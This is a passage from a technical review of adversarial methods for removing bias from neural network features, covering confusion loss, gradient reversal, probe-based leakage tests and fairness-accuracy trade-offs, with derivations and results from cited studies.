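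Learning rate also confounds the comparison between single heads and pairs. Single heads with the confusion loss trained at ten times the learning rate of the backbone, as Alvi and colleagues recommend. With two heads, this seemed to make training unstable, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei dropped the higher rate. A slower head is more likely to lag behind the backbone, so some of the harm they attribute to combining heads may come from the lower learning rate.

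### Skin tone

In a follow-up, *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) used a single head to remove skin tone. They trained a network on tumours in the two lightest of six skin types and tested it on darker skin. The hybrid raised the AUC from 0.872 to 0.883 on the two middle types and from 0.835 to 0.853 on the two darkest. The gap between these groups narrowed only from 0.037 to 0.030.

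The ISIC images have no skin tone labels, so the researchers generated them automatically. Their program samples eight small patches near the edges of each picture, takes the lightest as healthy skin and converts its colour to one of the six skin types. On images that people had already labelled, the result was within one type of the human label 61% of the time. Random guessing would achieve about 44% if the six types were equally common.

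Despite these poor labels, a ResNeXt-101 with the confusion loss averaged 0.813 over the same five test sets, slightly more than with the camera head. The improvement may come from removing differences in lighting rather than skin tone. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspect that the program labels dark pictures as dark skin, in which case the head would partly have learned to recognise lighting. They call for further analysis to confirm that the method removed the intended bias, and warn that relying on the method could distract from the imbalance in the data.

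### Why heads can interfere

The main head and all the bias heads use the same features. Removing each spurious variation leaves the backbone fewer ways to represent the main task, particularly if most of its layers are frozen. In the face experiments, only two layers could change to meet the objectives of one main head and three bias heads.

The heads' gradients can also oppose each other. Suppose each head is a single layer with two classes. Let $p_m$ be the probability that head $m$ gives to its first class, and let $v_m$ be the difference between its two weight vectors. The gradient of the combined confusion loss with respect to the embedding $f$ is

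$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{conf}}}{\partial f}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_m-\tfrac12\right)v_m .$$

If the vectors $v_m$ are at right angles, a small step that confuses one head leaves the others' outputs unchanged. But if two biases are correlated in the training data, their heads may use similar directions. Among the film actors, the direction from "woman" to "man" could overlap with the direction from "younger" to "older".

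Suppose a gender head and an age head have unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8, and each assigns 90% probability to the correct class. For an older man, the gender head pushes the embedding towards "woman" and the age head pushes it towards "younger", which is nearly the same direction. The combined push on the gender score is proportional to $0.4+0.8\times0.4=0.72$. For an older woman, the gender head pushes towards "man" while the age head still pushes towards "younger". The combined push is then only $0.4-0.8\times0.4=0.08$, so the people who contradict the correlation receive the weakest correction.

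This conflict slows training but does not have to prevent the biases from being removed. An embedding with thousands of features can have a point where every head's output is uniform, as long as no head's direction is a combination of the others'. Retraining the heads also changes their directions. A head's confusion gradient shrinks to zero as its output becomes uniform, so a head that the backbone has already confused stops affecting the others.

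Gradient reversal lacks this safeguard. Its gradient is largest when a head is confidently wrong, so one such head can dominate the summed gradient even though the backbone should need no further updates from it. This may have contributed to the poor results with seven heads. Reversal alone doesn't explain the failures, though, because both heads used it in the best skin-lesion pair as well as the worst.

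### What separate heads can miss

Leaving out a head is also risky, because a network that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, the benchmark in which the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. A network that stops using the background can still be right on 95% of these images by using the object.

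Li and colleagues compared four methods that use bias labels, mostly to reweight or resample the training images, but don't use bias heads. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on images where only the object was misleading. When the methods had labels only for the background, this drop grew to between 14 and 36 points. With labels only for the object, the drop on misleading backgrounds grew from 15 points to between 19 and 60. With labels for both cues, every method reduced both drops, but accuracy on images like the training data fell from 98% to between 71% and 92%.

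These results favour removing all the known biases together, but separate heads may not remove information about combinations of them. Suppose young women, older women, young men and older men are equally common, and a feature is 1 for young women and older men and 0 for everyone else. The feature is 1 for half of the women and half of the men, so it can't be used alone to predict gender better than chance. The same is true of age. Ideal heads for gender and age would therefore both give uniform outputs, even though the feature perfectly separates women from men among young people.

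A head with four classes, one per combination, would detect this feature. But it would need photographs labelled for both age and gender, so the engineer could no longer use a separate dataset for each. The number of classes also multiplies with each added attribute. The two genders, four ancestries and five poses in the face experiments make 40 combinations, some of them probably rare.

### A 2025 method without opposing heads

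Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, address several labelled biases with a separate network, called an encoder, for each bias, rather than with heads trained against the backbone. In the first stage, they train each encoder to recognise its bias, and the main head receives the backbone's features plus a weighted sum of the encoders' features. Encoders whose features are more similar to the backbone's get more weight. This is meant to make the backbone learn mainly what the bias features don't already supply.

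In the second stage, the main head receives only the backbone's features $h$. For each bias $j$, the method takes the encoder's features $b_j$ and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as $h$:

$$l_j=b_j-\frac{h^\top b_j}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h .$$

Training then minimises the main loss plus 0.01 times the penalty

$$\sum_j\left(\nabla_h L_{\text{main}}\cdot l_j\right)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero when a small change in the features along $l_j$ would leave the main loss unchanged. It therefore discourages the main head from relying on the bias but, unlike the confusion loss, doesn't require the backbone to remove the information. Dwivedi and colleagues call the result "provable invariance", which is too strong because the penalty covers only small changes along one direction per bias.

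They tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour and background colour both matched the digit in most training images. On test images without these correlations, accuracy was as follows.

| Share of training images with the usual colour | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | Dwivedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 95% | 57.9% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 25.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |

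The method also improved gender recognition in everyday photographs where sports equipment or kitchen objects tend to appear with one gender. On images that contradict the pattern for sports objects, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 83.9%, compared with 77.8% for the best earlier method. For kitchen objects it rose from 67.4% to 83.4%, slightly above the earlier method's 83.1%. The comparison did not include the confusion loss.

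Make-up was harder to separate from gender. On celebrity photographs of people who contradict the usual link between gender and heavy make-up, the method raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.0%. But a measure of how much the predictions exaggerate the links between gender and cosmetics fell only from 0.37 to 0.35, and Dwivedi and colleagues accept that gender remains partly entangled with make-up. Their training also uses every bias label for each image, so it can't combine separately labelled datasets as Alvi and colleagues' heads can.

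*BiasEdit* (2026) doesn't need such labels because it detects the biased attributes automatically. In celebrity photographs where smiling was correlated with both gender and age, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 46.9% to 63.4%, while accuracy on images like the training data stayed at about 96.5%. The best of the seven other debiasing methods compared reached 53.8% in the worst group, and two did worse than ordinary training.

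## Why a fooled bias head does not prove the information is gone

The confusion loss trains the embedding to fool one bias head, with a fixed size and its current weights. The embedding is invariant to the bias only if no possible classifier can predict the bias from it better than chance. The loss can therefore reach its minimum while the embedding still contains information about the bias that another classifier could use.

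A successful probe proves more than a failed one. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) express this as a bound on the mutual information between the bias $b$ and the features $f$. For any classifier that assigns probability $q(b\mid f)$ to the true class,

$$I(b;f)\;\ge\;H(b)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(b\mid f)\big].$$

If women and men are equally common, $H(b)$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a probe has an average loss of 0.60 on new photographs, the features contain at least 0.09 units of information about gender. If its loss is 0.69, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any features.

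The backbone can even fool a head without removing any information. Suppose the head predicts a person's gender with 99% confidence, which corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between its two scores. If the backbone divides every feature by 100 and the head has no constant term, the difference shrinks to 0.046 and the head's confidence falls to 51%. The confusion loss is then almost at its minimum, but multiplying the features by 100 would restore the original values. A fully retrained head would compensate for the smaller scale, but a head updated in only a few small steps might not. To prevent a similar trick, Öztürk and colleagues rescale every feature to a standard spread before passing it to their classifier.

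### A bias hidden in the product of two features

A head can also be too simple to detect the bias, however long it trains. Suppose two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each take the value +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the bias is their product, $b=f_1f_2$.

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Bias $b$ | $f_1+f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
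| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

A single-layer bias head computes a score $s=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+c$, and its bias classification loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-bs})$. This function is convex, so the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the average value of $bs$. Since $bf_1=f_2$ and $bf_2=f_1$, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[bs]=w_1\mathbb{E}[f_2]+w_2\mathbb{E}[f_1]+c\,\mathbb{E}[b]=0.$$

The average loss therefore cannot fall below $\log 2$, and it reaches $\log 2$ only when $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are all zero. The ideal single-layer head then outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every example. This puts the confusion loss at its minimum, so the backbone receives no gradient and the bias stays in the features.

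A probe with two hidden units recovers the bias perfectly. One unit computes $\max(0,f_1+f_2)$ and the other $\max(0,-f_1-f_2)$. Their sum is 2 when the bias is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so subtracting 1 gives $b$.

A single-layer main head trained with cross-entropy can't exploit this bias either. Even if the task label matched $b$ in 95% of the training examples, the same calculation would give weights of zero on $f_1$ and $f_2$. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* that the last layer of a binary classifier cannot use nonlinear information about a spurious concept. Such information matters when the main head has several layers or someone reuses the embedding for another purpose.

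Real embeddings contain a lot of information that linear classifiers miss. Öztürk and colleagues applied a method that provably defeats linear classifiers to the embeddings of a face recognition network. A single-layer probe's accuracy on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a probe with four hidden layers scored 96.0%, compared with 95.8% before. *FairSplit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for CLIP, a widely used image model. After the paper's method separated out a sensitive attribute, linear probes identified it from the remaining features only 50% to 64% of the time, but probes with two hidden layers recovered it in every setting.

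### Leakage from tweets

The best-known demonstration of leakage after adversarial training is *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and whether it had mentioned another user. The adversarial training was meant to remove information about the tweet author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an automatic method based on the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect. The gender and age labels covered 436 Twitter users. The data was balanced so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time and the task label did not predict the author's race, gender or age.

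The backbone was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The main head and the bias head each had one hidden layer, and gradient reversal trained the backbone against the bias head. The bias head's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the backbone and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. The table gives its accuracy on the development set.

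| Task | Property | Probe after ordinary training | Probe after gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Gradient reversal removed 59% of the probe's accuracy above chance in the sentiment task, but only 16% for gender. On the same tweets, the sentiment network's bias head was right 49.0% of the time and the new probe 56.0% of the time. The two had the same design and training data, so the difference came from training the probe on features that had stopped changing. A probe for race did better still, at 59.7%, on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

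One possible explanation was that the backbone had learned to remove the information from the features of its training tweets but not from those of new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training probes on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the rest. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information remained even in the features of tweets used to train the backbone to remove it. Rare words may be partly responsible. The tweets for which the probes consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words, and the network has fewer chances during training to adjust its features for those words.

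Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. For race in the sentiment task, bias heads with 500 to 8,000 hidden units did no better than the original 300. Giving the reversed gradient more weight didn't help either, and at five times the original weight the network stopped learning the main task. Five bias heads with different random starting weights reduced leakage from 56.0% to 54.8%, although accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five epochs. With ten heads, the network could not learn the main task. The test set had 10,000 tweets, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The improvement from five heads is therefore only slightly larger than chance variation.

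The stronger adversaries reduced leakage more for gender and age, to as low as 54.1% for gender and 53.2% for age. But when race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, a balanced probe identified race more often with larger heads (63.8% to 69.4% of the time) than with the original head (60.6%). Restarting the bias head at intervals, training it before the removal began, and giving it more layers did not improve the results further.

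A year later, Elazar and four other researchers questioned part of this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett et al., 2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments with test authors who did not appear in the training data. After gradient reversal, the probes were right 53.7% of the time on gender and 53.5% on age. On tweets from 100 newly collected authors, accuracy on gender was 52.6%, which was not significantly above chance. Most results on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media were also close to 50%, though age in blogs was a clear exception at 55.1%.

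Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned chance patterns in one sample, which would not bias predictions about new people. Probes trained on the ordinary network, with no bias removal, also mostly failed to transfer. They did not retest race, so the 59.7% on unseen tweets remains the stronger evidence of leakage.

### Does the confusion loss leak too?

Elazar and Goldberg didn't test the confusion loss or use images. They also didn't retrain the bias head to convergence before each backbone update, which the 2018 algorithm of Alvi and colleagues does. Some of the leakage may come from defects specific to gradient reversal, such as its weak gradient when the head is nearly certain. But the more basic problem applies to both gradient reversal and the confusion loss, because each trains the backbone against a particular head.

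Öztürk and colleagues provide closer evidence, because their method has the same uniform target. It converts the embeddings of a frozen face recognition network into shorter ones, and trains the conversion to maximise the entropy of a classifier's output. In one variant, that classifier's accuracy on gender was at most 51.8% across four loss weights, yet a new probe scored at least 62.2%. Part of this gap may be because the classifier received randomly perturbed features, while the probe received clean ones.

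Their main version left much less gender information in the embeddings. Its classifier also trains on stored embeddings from earlier batches, so the conversion can't keep gender in directions that the classifier has stopped using. At a setting where the strongest of four kinds of probe identified gender at most 52.5% of the time, the embeddings still matched 82.4% of same-person pairs, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. A uniform target can therefore bring both the original head and new probes close to chance.

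In the same comparison, Öztürk and colleagues included controls that discard dimensions of the embedding without using gender labels. At every level of gender leakage between 54.6% and 91.0%, these controls balanced leakage and matching accuracy better than *PASS*, the face recognition method that applies the confusion loss with several classifiers. Some of the earlier success of *PASS* in lowering probe accuracy may therefore come from compressing the features rather than from targeting gender.

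Results from other 2026 work are mixed. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, which used mouse gene activity data, a simple linear probe could still recover the unwanted attributes from the features after adversarial training. The leakage generally shrank as the adversarial loss was given more weight, though not steadily. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* had a more encouraging result with gradient reversal on a model for tabular data. A new probe made of many decision trees then had an AUC of 0.542 on the sensitive attribute, down from 0.746.

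### A probe can succeed for the wrong reason

Probes can also make removal look less complete than it is, because a probe uses anything that predicts its label. If most of the older people in a set of photographs are men, a probe can predict gender from features that describe only age.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen even when the probe doesn't need the extra features. Suppose an embedding has one feature for gender and one for age, and the dataset contains these four kinds of people:

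| Gender | Gender feature | Age feature | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Man | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Woman | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Woman | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The gender feature alone classifies everyone correctly, but the people nearest the boundary are only 1 unit away. A probe that adds the two features also classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest people are 1.41 units from its boundary. Training that maximizes the margin leads to the second probe, and long training with cross-entropy tends towards the same solution. If a removal method then deletes whatever the probe uses, it deletes information about age.

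Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear network, a bias head can be just as accurate on a clean backbone as on one that uses the bias, while the main head has a wider margin on the biased one. Training may then produce the biased backbone. The proof assumes frozen lower layers and margin-based losses, so it doesn't directly cover the confusion loss.

Their experiments show how hard it is to interpret a probe's accuracy. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and tried to remove information about negation words, which often appear in contradictions, from its embeddings. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on how often negation and contradiction went together. An embedding that still contained negation could give that result, but a perfectly cleaned one would too, because the contradiction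 features alone predict negation that well.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) separate what the task label reveals about the bias from what the embedding adds. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of positive task labels in the two bias groups. The label alone predicts the group with an AUC of

$$\frac12+\frac{|\pi_1-\pi_0|}{2}.$$

If the shares are 80% and 20%, the label alone gives an AUC of 0.80. A probe with a higher AUC must be using information beyond the label, but one with a lower AUC may have failed to find such information even though it is there.

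Correlation can even make a probe fail overall when the bias is easy to read among examples with the same label. Consider any linear score computed from the embedding, with an average of $m_1$ for positive examples and $m_0$ for negative ones. If the score reveals nothing about the bias within either label, its averages in the two bias groups differ by

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

This is zero only if the bias and the task are uncorrelated or the average score is the same for both task labels. If the bias and the task are correlated, an embedding that keeps linear information about the task can't hide the bias from linear probes both overall and within each label at the same time.

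A probe can fail to recover group membership across a whole dataset but still recover it among people with the same task label. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried to make features independent of demographic group, then trained five new probes on held-out data to predict the group. On a Dutch dataset, the best probe's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52, almost chance, but was 0.79 among people with the same task label. Their method used invertible networks rather than bias heads, but the same arithmetic applies to any method.

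### Information present and information used

A probe measures what information an embedding contains, but the main head may not use much of that information. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) compared seven ways of reducing reliance on shortcuts. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, ordinary training gave 11.8% accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy. Retraining only the classifier raised this to 81.3%. Yet linear probes identified the background among birds of the same class with 84.6% accuracy on average across the seven methods, compared with 85.0% after ordinary training.

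Lu and Ji then tested whether the original head could still use the background. Within each class of bird, they found the direction $u$ in embedding space that separates the two backgrounds. They tripled each embedding's component along that direction, measured from the class average $\mu$, and passed the result to the unchanged head. For a single-layer head with weight vector $w$, this changes the score of an embedding $h$ by

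$$2\,(w\cdot u)\,\big(u\cdot(h-\mu)\big).$$

The change is zero for every embedding if the head gives no weight to $u$. A network retrained on balanced data was little affected. Four methods adapted from *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model forget something, often became much less accurate in the worst group. The test shows that a head is sensitive to the background, but it doesn't measure how often real photographs would trigger the error, because the altered embeddings may not resemble those of any photograph.

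A more direct test is to change only the bias in the input and check whether the prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues did this with artificial sentences whose length was the spurious cue, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's digital rulers allow the same check on images of skin lesions. The test is much harder to run for a property such as sex. Parikh and colleagues point out that changing a patient's demographic group may also change their anatomy and how a disease appears, so the result depends on what the researcher decides to hold fixed.

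When no clean edit is possible, Kumar and colleagues compare accuracy on examples that contradict the usual correlation. Their reference is a classifier trained on data with only one value of the bias, so it can't learn the shortcut. If the reference is right on 80% of these examples and the network under test on 60%, the *spuriousness score* is $|1-0.60/0.80|=0.25$. Adversarial training lowered this score in the contradiction task but left it well above zero, and did not significantly reduce it in two tasks with tweets. It also made a classifier that initially did not use the bias start using it.

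### How to test for removal

These results suggest a test with five steps:

1. **Train new probes on frozen embeddings.** Include a single-layer probe, larger networks and a different type of classifier, such as decision trees or nearest neighbours. Standardise the features, give the bias classes equal weight, and report the strongest probe.
2. **Run the same probes on comparison networks.** The probes should succeed after ordinary training, or their later failure means little. If the removal method also shortens the embedding, include a control that shortens it without bias labels.
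3. **Test on unseen people or sites.** Splitting one person's photographs between training and testing lets a probe recognise the person instead of the bias. If the network will be used in a new setting, test leakage there too.
4. **Break the link with the task.** Balance the probe's data so that the bias and the task label are uncorrelated, or train and test separately within each task label. An average over the labels can hide leakage in one of them.
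5. **Check the predictions separately.** Change only the bias where that is possible. Otherwise, compare accuracy on examples that contradict the correlation with that of a classifier that could not learn it.

The best of several probes will tend to score slightly above chance even if no bias information remains, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. Öztürk and colleagues therefore count anything up to 52.5% as near chance for gender. Repeating the procedure with randomly shuffled bias labels would measure this effect for a particular dataset.

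The probes and the prediction check can disagree. If the probes can recover the bias but the predictions don't depend on it, the embedding still contains the information and the main head isn't using it. That may be acceptable in a finished network, but a new head trained on skewed data could start using it, as happened in Deng and colleagues' experiment with blond hair. If the probes fail but changing the bias changes the predictions, the probes were most likely too weak.

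## What removal costs when the bias and the task are correlated

If most of the older people in a training set of photographs are men, features that reveal age also reveal gender, even if they describe only wrinkles and grey hair. A confusion loss that fully succeeded on those photographs would have to remove these features. The stronger the correlation, the more performance on the main task must fall, and a short proof gives a lower bound on the drop.

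### A lower bound on the error

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) considers a yes-or-no task and a bias with two values. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of positive labels in the two bias groups, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be a classifier's error rates in them. If the features are invariant, the classifier answers "yes" for the same share $q$ of each group.

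Suppose 95% of the labels in a group are positive and the classifier answers "yes" for only 50% of the group. It must then be wrong about at least 45% of the group. In general, $e_b$ is at least $|\pi_b-q|$, so

$$|\pi_1-\pi_0|\;\le\;|\pi_1-q|+|q-\pi_0|\;\le\;e_1+e_0 .$$

With label rates of 95% and 5%, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.9. If the groups are the same size, the average error on the skewed data is at least 45%, barely better than guessing. A perfect classifier would answer "yes" for 95% of one group and 5% of the other, so it violates the invariance that the confusion loss is meant to produce. On balanced data the two label rates are equal and the bound is zero.

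The bound weights both groups equally, but overall accuracy weights them by size, so it can be high even when the network does badly on the smaller group. Suppose the group with 5% positive labels makes up 90% of the data. A network that always predicts "no" is invariant and right 86% of the time, but it is wrong on 95% of the smaller group.

Incomplete removal weakens the bound. If the shares of "yes" answers in the two groups differ by $g$, the groups' error rates must sum to at least $|\pi_1-\pi_0|-g$. Zhao and Gordon tested this trade-off on US census records, using a network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In the records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. Zhao and Gordon trained the network against a classifier that predicted gender from the network's features.

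| Weight of the adversarial loss | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Closing most of the gap raised overall error by about one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added 3.5 points of error and closed almost none of the remaining gap. The bound doesn't explain these increases, because the ordinary network's error rates already summed to more than 19.7%. An adversarial loss can therefore raise error more than the bound requires.

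### Accuracy on balanced data

An engineer removing a bias usually cares about accuracy on balanced data, where the bound is zero. But the confusion loss acts on the skewed training data, and making the features invariant to the bias on that data also limits accuracy on balanced data.

Let $t_b$ be the share of positive examples in group $b$ for which the classifier answers "yes", and $u_b$ the share of negative examples for which it does. With label rates of 95% and 5%, equal shares of "yes" answers in the skewed data mean that

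$$0.95\,t_1+0.05\,u_1=0.05\,t_0+0.95\,u_0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_1-u_0=\tfrac{1}{19}(t_0-u_1).$$

Accuracy on data with equal numbers of all four kinds of example is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14\big(t_1-u_1+t_0-u_0\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{5}{19}(t_0-u_1)\;\le\;76\%.$$

A classifier that ignores the bias treats both groups alike, so $t_1=t_0$ and $u_1=u_0$. The condition then requires $t=u$, so the classifier predicts "yes" as often for negative examples as for positive ones. Its accuracy on balanced data is 50%. By the same argument, if the distribution of the whole embedding depends only on the task label, and the embedding is also invariant on the skewed data, it contains no information about the task.

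To reach 76% accuracy, a classifier has to use the bias in reverse. It must be right about every example that contradicts the usual pattern and wrong about nearly half of those that follow it. Removing the bias completely when the data is skewed therefore produces either a useless classifier or one with the opposite bias.

### A comparison on object recognition

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared the confusion loss with several alternatives on CIFAR-10S, a dataset of 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object. In five classes, 95% of the training pictures are in colour and the rest are grey. In the other five, the proportions are reversed. The test set contains every picture in both versions, so colour does not help identify the class there.

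The skew lowered accuracy. An ordinary network got 89.0% of the colour test pictures right, while a network trained only on grey pictures got 93.0%. The table gives average accuracy over both versions of the test pictures.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Oversampling the rare combinations | 89.1% |
| Confusion loss | 83.8% |
| Gradient reversal, with a projection step | 84.1% |
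| One head for class and colour, probabilities summed | 87.3% |
| The same head, predictions adjusted to a target distribution | 88.6% |
| The same head, corrected for training frequencies | 90.3% |
| Separate heads, using the one for the picture's colour type | 88.9% |
| Separate heads, scores summed | 92.0% |

(The text of the article gives 83.4% for the confusion loss, slightly less than its table.)

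The joint head has 20 outputs, such as "colour cat" and "grey cat". Adding the two probabilities for "cat" preserves the skew, because the head has learned that some combinations are rare. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each probability by the frequency of its combination in the training data. The alternative is to adjust the predictions for the whole test set together until each class is predicted about equally often for colour and grey images.

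The most accurate method uses two ten-class heads on one backbone. One head trains only on colour pictures and the other only on grey ones, so neither can use the presence of colour to tell classes apart. At test time, the network adds the two heads' scores for each class. This method does not remove colour information from the features.

Both adversarial methods did worse than no remedy. Some of the drop may come from the training settings, because Wang and colleagues used a different optimiser and number of epochs for the adversarial networks. But they tuned those networks on held-out images, and the drop of nearly five points is several times the variation between runs.

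The adversarial networks also did not remove all the colour information. A linear probe identified the colour type 99.0% of the time before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the probe's pictures had the training skew. If they did, the colour type could be guessed from the class alone 95% of the time, so a fall to 78.2% would suggest that adversarial training had removed class information too. If the pictures were balanced, 78.2% would mean that a lot of colour information remained.

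The accuracy figures are separate evidence that removal was incomplete. Grouping the ten classes into "mostly colour" and "mostly grey" turns CIFAR-10S into the 95/5 problem above, so exactly invariant predictions could be right at most 76% of the time on the balanced test. Both adversarial networks exceeded that limit.

Predictions also became slightly more dependent on colour. Wang and colleagues measured how far the pictures assigned to each class departed from an even split between colour and grey. The average departure was 0.074 for the ordinary network and 0.101 for the network trained with the confusion loss. The measure ignores direction, so the dependence with the confusion loss could be the original bias or its reverse.

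### Useful features that reveal the bias

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to *redundant encoding*, meaning that useful features can together reveal the bias even if none records it directly. They give the example of a bank that wants to assess loan applications without regard to gender. Work as a nurse suggests that an applicant is a woman, but the bank needs the applicant's employment history to judge the loan. Making gender impossible to infer would mean discarding some of that history.

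To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues trained a network only on colour pictures, so that it had no skew to learn from. A linear probe on its features could still tell colour pictures from grey ones 82% of the time. They infer that removing this ability would harm recognition. That doesn't quite follow, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. Rahbar found that even networks with random weights preserve information about which scanner took a brain scan. The skew is a more certain source of conflict between removal and recognition in CIFAR-10S, because a picture's class usually reveals whether it is colour or grey.

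### The same comparison on faces and with less data

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with a network that recognises attributes such as "smiling". On average, 80% of the training photographs with a given attribute showed the same gender. They scored each method by mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it. They weighted the photographs so that men and women with the attribute counted equally.

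The confusion loss lowered this score from 74.7 to 71.9. Separate heads for men and women raised it to 76.3, and oversampling to 77.6. Most of the gain from separate heads came from the most skewed attributes, and every attribute with a skew above 80% improved.

The selection rule for the CelebA network probably makes the confusion loss look better than it was. Wang and colleagues tried many settings and kept the most accurate network among those where a gender classifier had lost at least 1% of its accuracy. The chosen network could therefore have lost very little gender information, yet its score still fell by 2.8 points. The CelebA figures come from single training runs, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

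Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, repeated both tests with 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10S, the confusion loss now scored slightly higher than ordinary training (42.6% compared with 41.6%), but separate heads reached 58.8%. The ordinary network relied much more on colour when it had little data, so there was more to gain from discouraging that reliance. On CelebA, the confusion loss did far more harm than before, lowering the score from 65.3 to 56.8 and nearly doubling the amount by which the network exaggerated the link between attributes and gender.

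### Why the extreme-bias faces improved

The gender classifiers of 2018 are the main evidence against this pattern. Alvi and colleagues trained them on actors whose gender and age group were perfectly correlated, and removing age raised their accuracy on balanced photographs by 16 and 20 points. The bound is one when the correlation is perfect, so removing age completely on the training photographs would have made it impossible to recognise gender in them.

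One possible explanation is that the age head learned from other photographs, which may have included the combinations of age and gender that each skewed set lacked. In Alvi and colleagues' full collection of actors, women are younger than men only on average, so a confusion loss computed on that collection would conflict much less with recognising gender. Training the age head on the skewed photographs alone would show how much the other photographs mattered.

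Alternatively, removal may have been far from complete. The confusion loss had a tenth of the weight of the main loss and could change only two layers of the backbone, and Alvi and colleagues report no probe results for these networks. In the skewed photographs, either all the women are young and all the men old, or the reverse, so recognising gender is enough to identify the age group. If the networks recognised gender at least as well in their training photographs as in the balanced ones, the age group in the training photographs could still be identified from their features more than 80% of the time.

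A weak confusion loss could still have helped by making the most obvious signs of age harder to use. The backbone started as a face recognition network, so it probably already had other good features for predicting gender. Kim and colleagues used a backbone trained on everyday objects and found much smaller gains, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Confusion within each class

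The conflict disappears if the features have to be independent of the bias only among examples with the same task label. A perfect classifier predicts the same label for every example in a class, so its predictions can't be used to infer the bias within that class.

The confusion loss needs only a small change to pursue this goal. The bias head receives the task label $y$ along with the embedding $f$, and the training weights make the bias classes count equally within each task class. The ideal head then outputs

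$$p_k=\frac{P(f\mid k,y)}{\sum_j P(f\mid j,y)},$$

which is uniform exactly when the features have the same distribution for every bias class within each task class. The drawback is that every image used for removal now needs a task label as well as a bias label. An engineer can no longer take the bias labels from a separate dataset that lacks task labels.

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, made the case for this condition and tested it with penalties other than the confusion loss. Their proof covers linear relationships. A signal $S$ determines the label, $L=\zeta S$, and in the training data it also influences the bias, $B=\alpha S+N$, where $N$ is independent noise. The best classifier recovers $S$ and outputs $L$, so its covariance with the bias is

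$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,B)=\zeta\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

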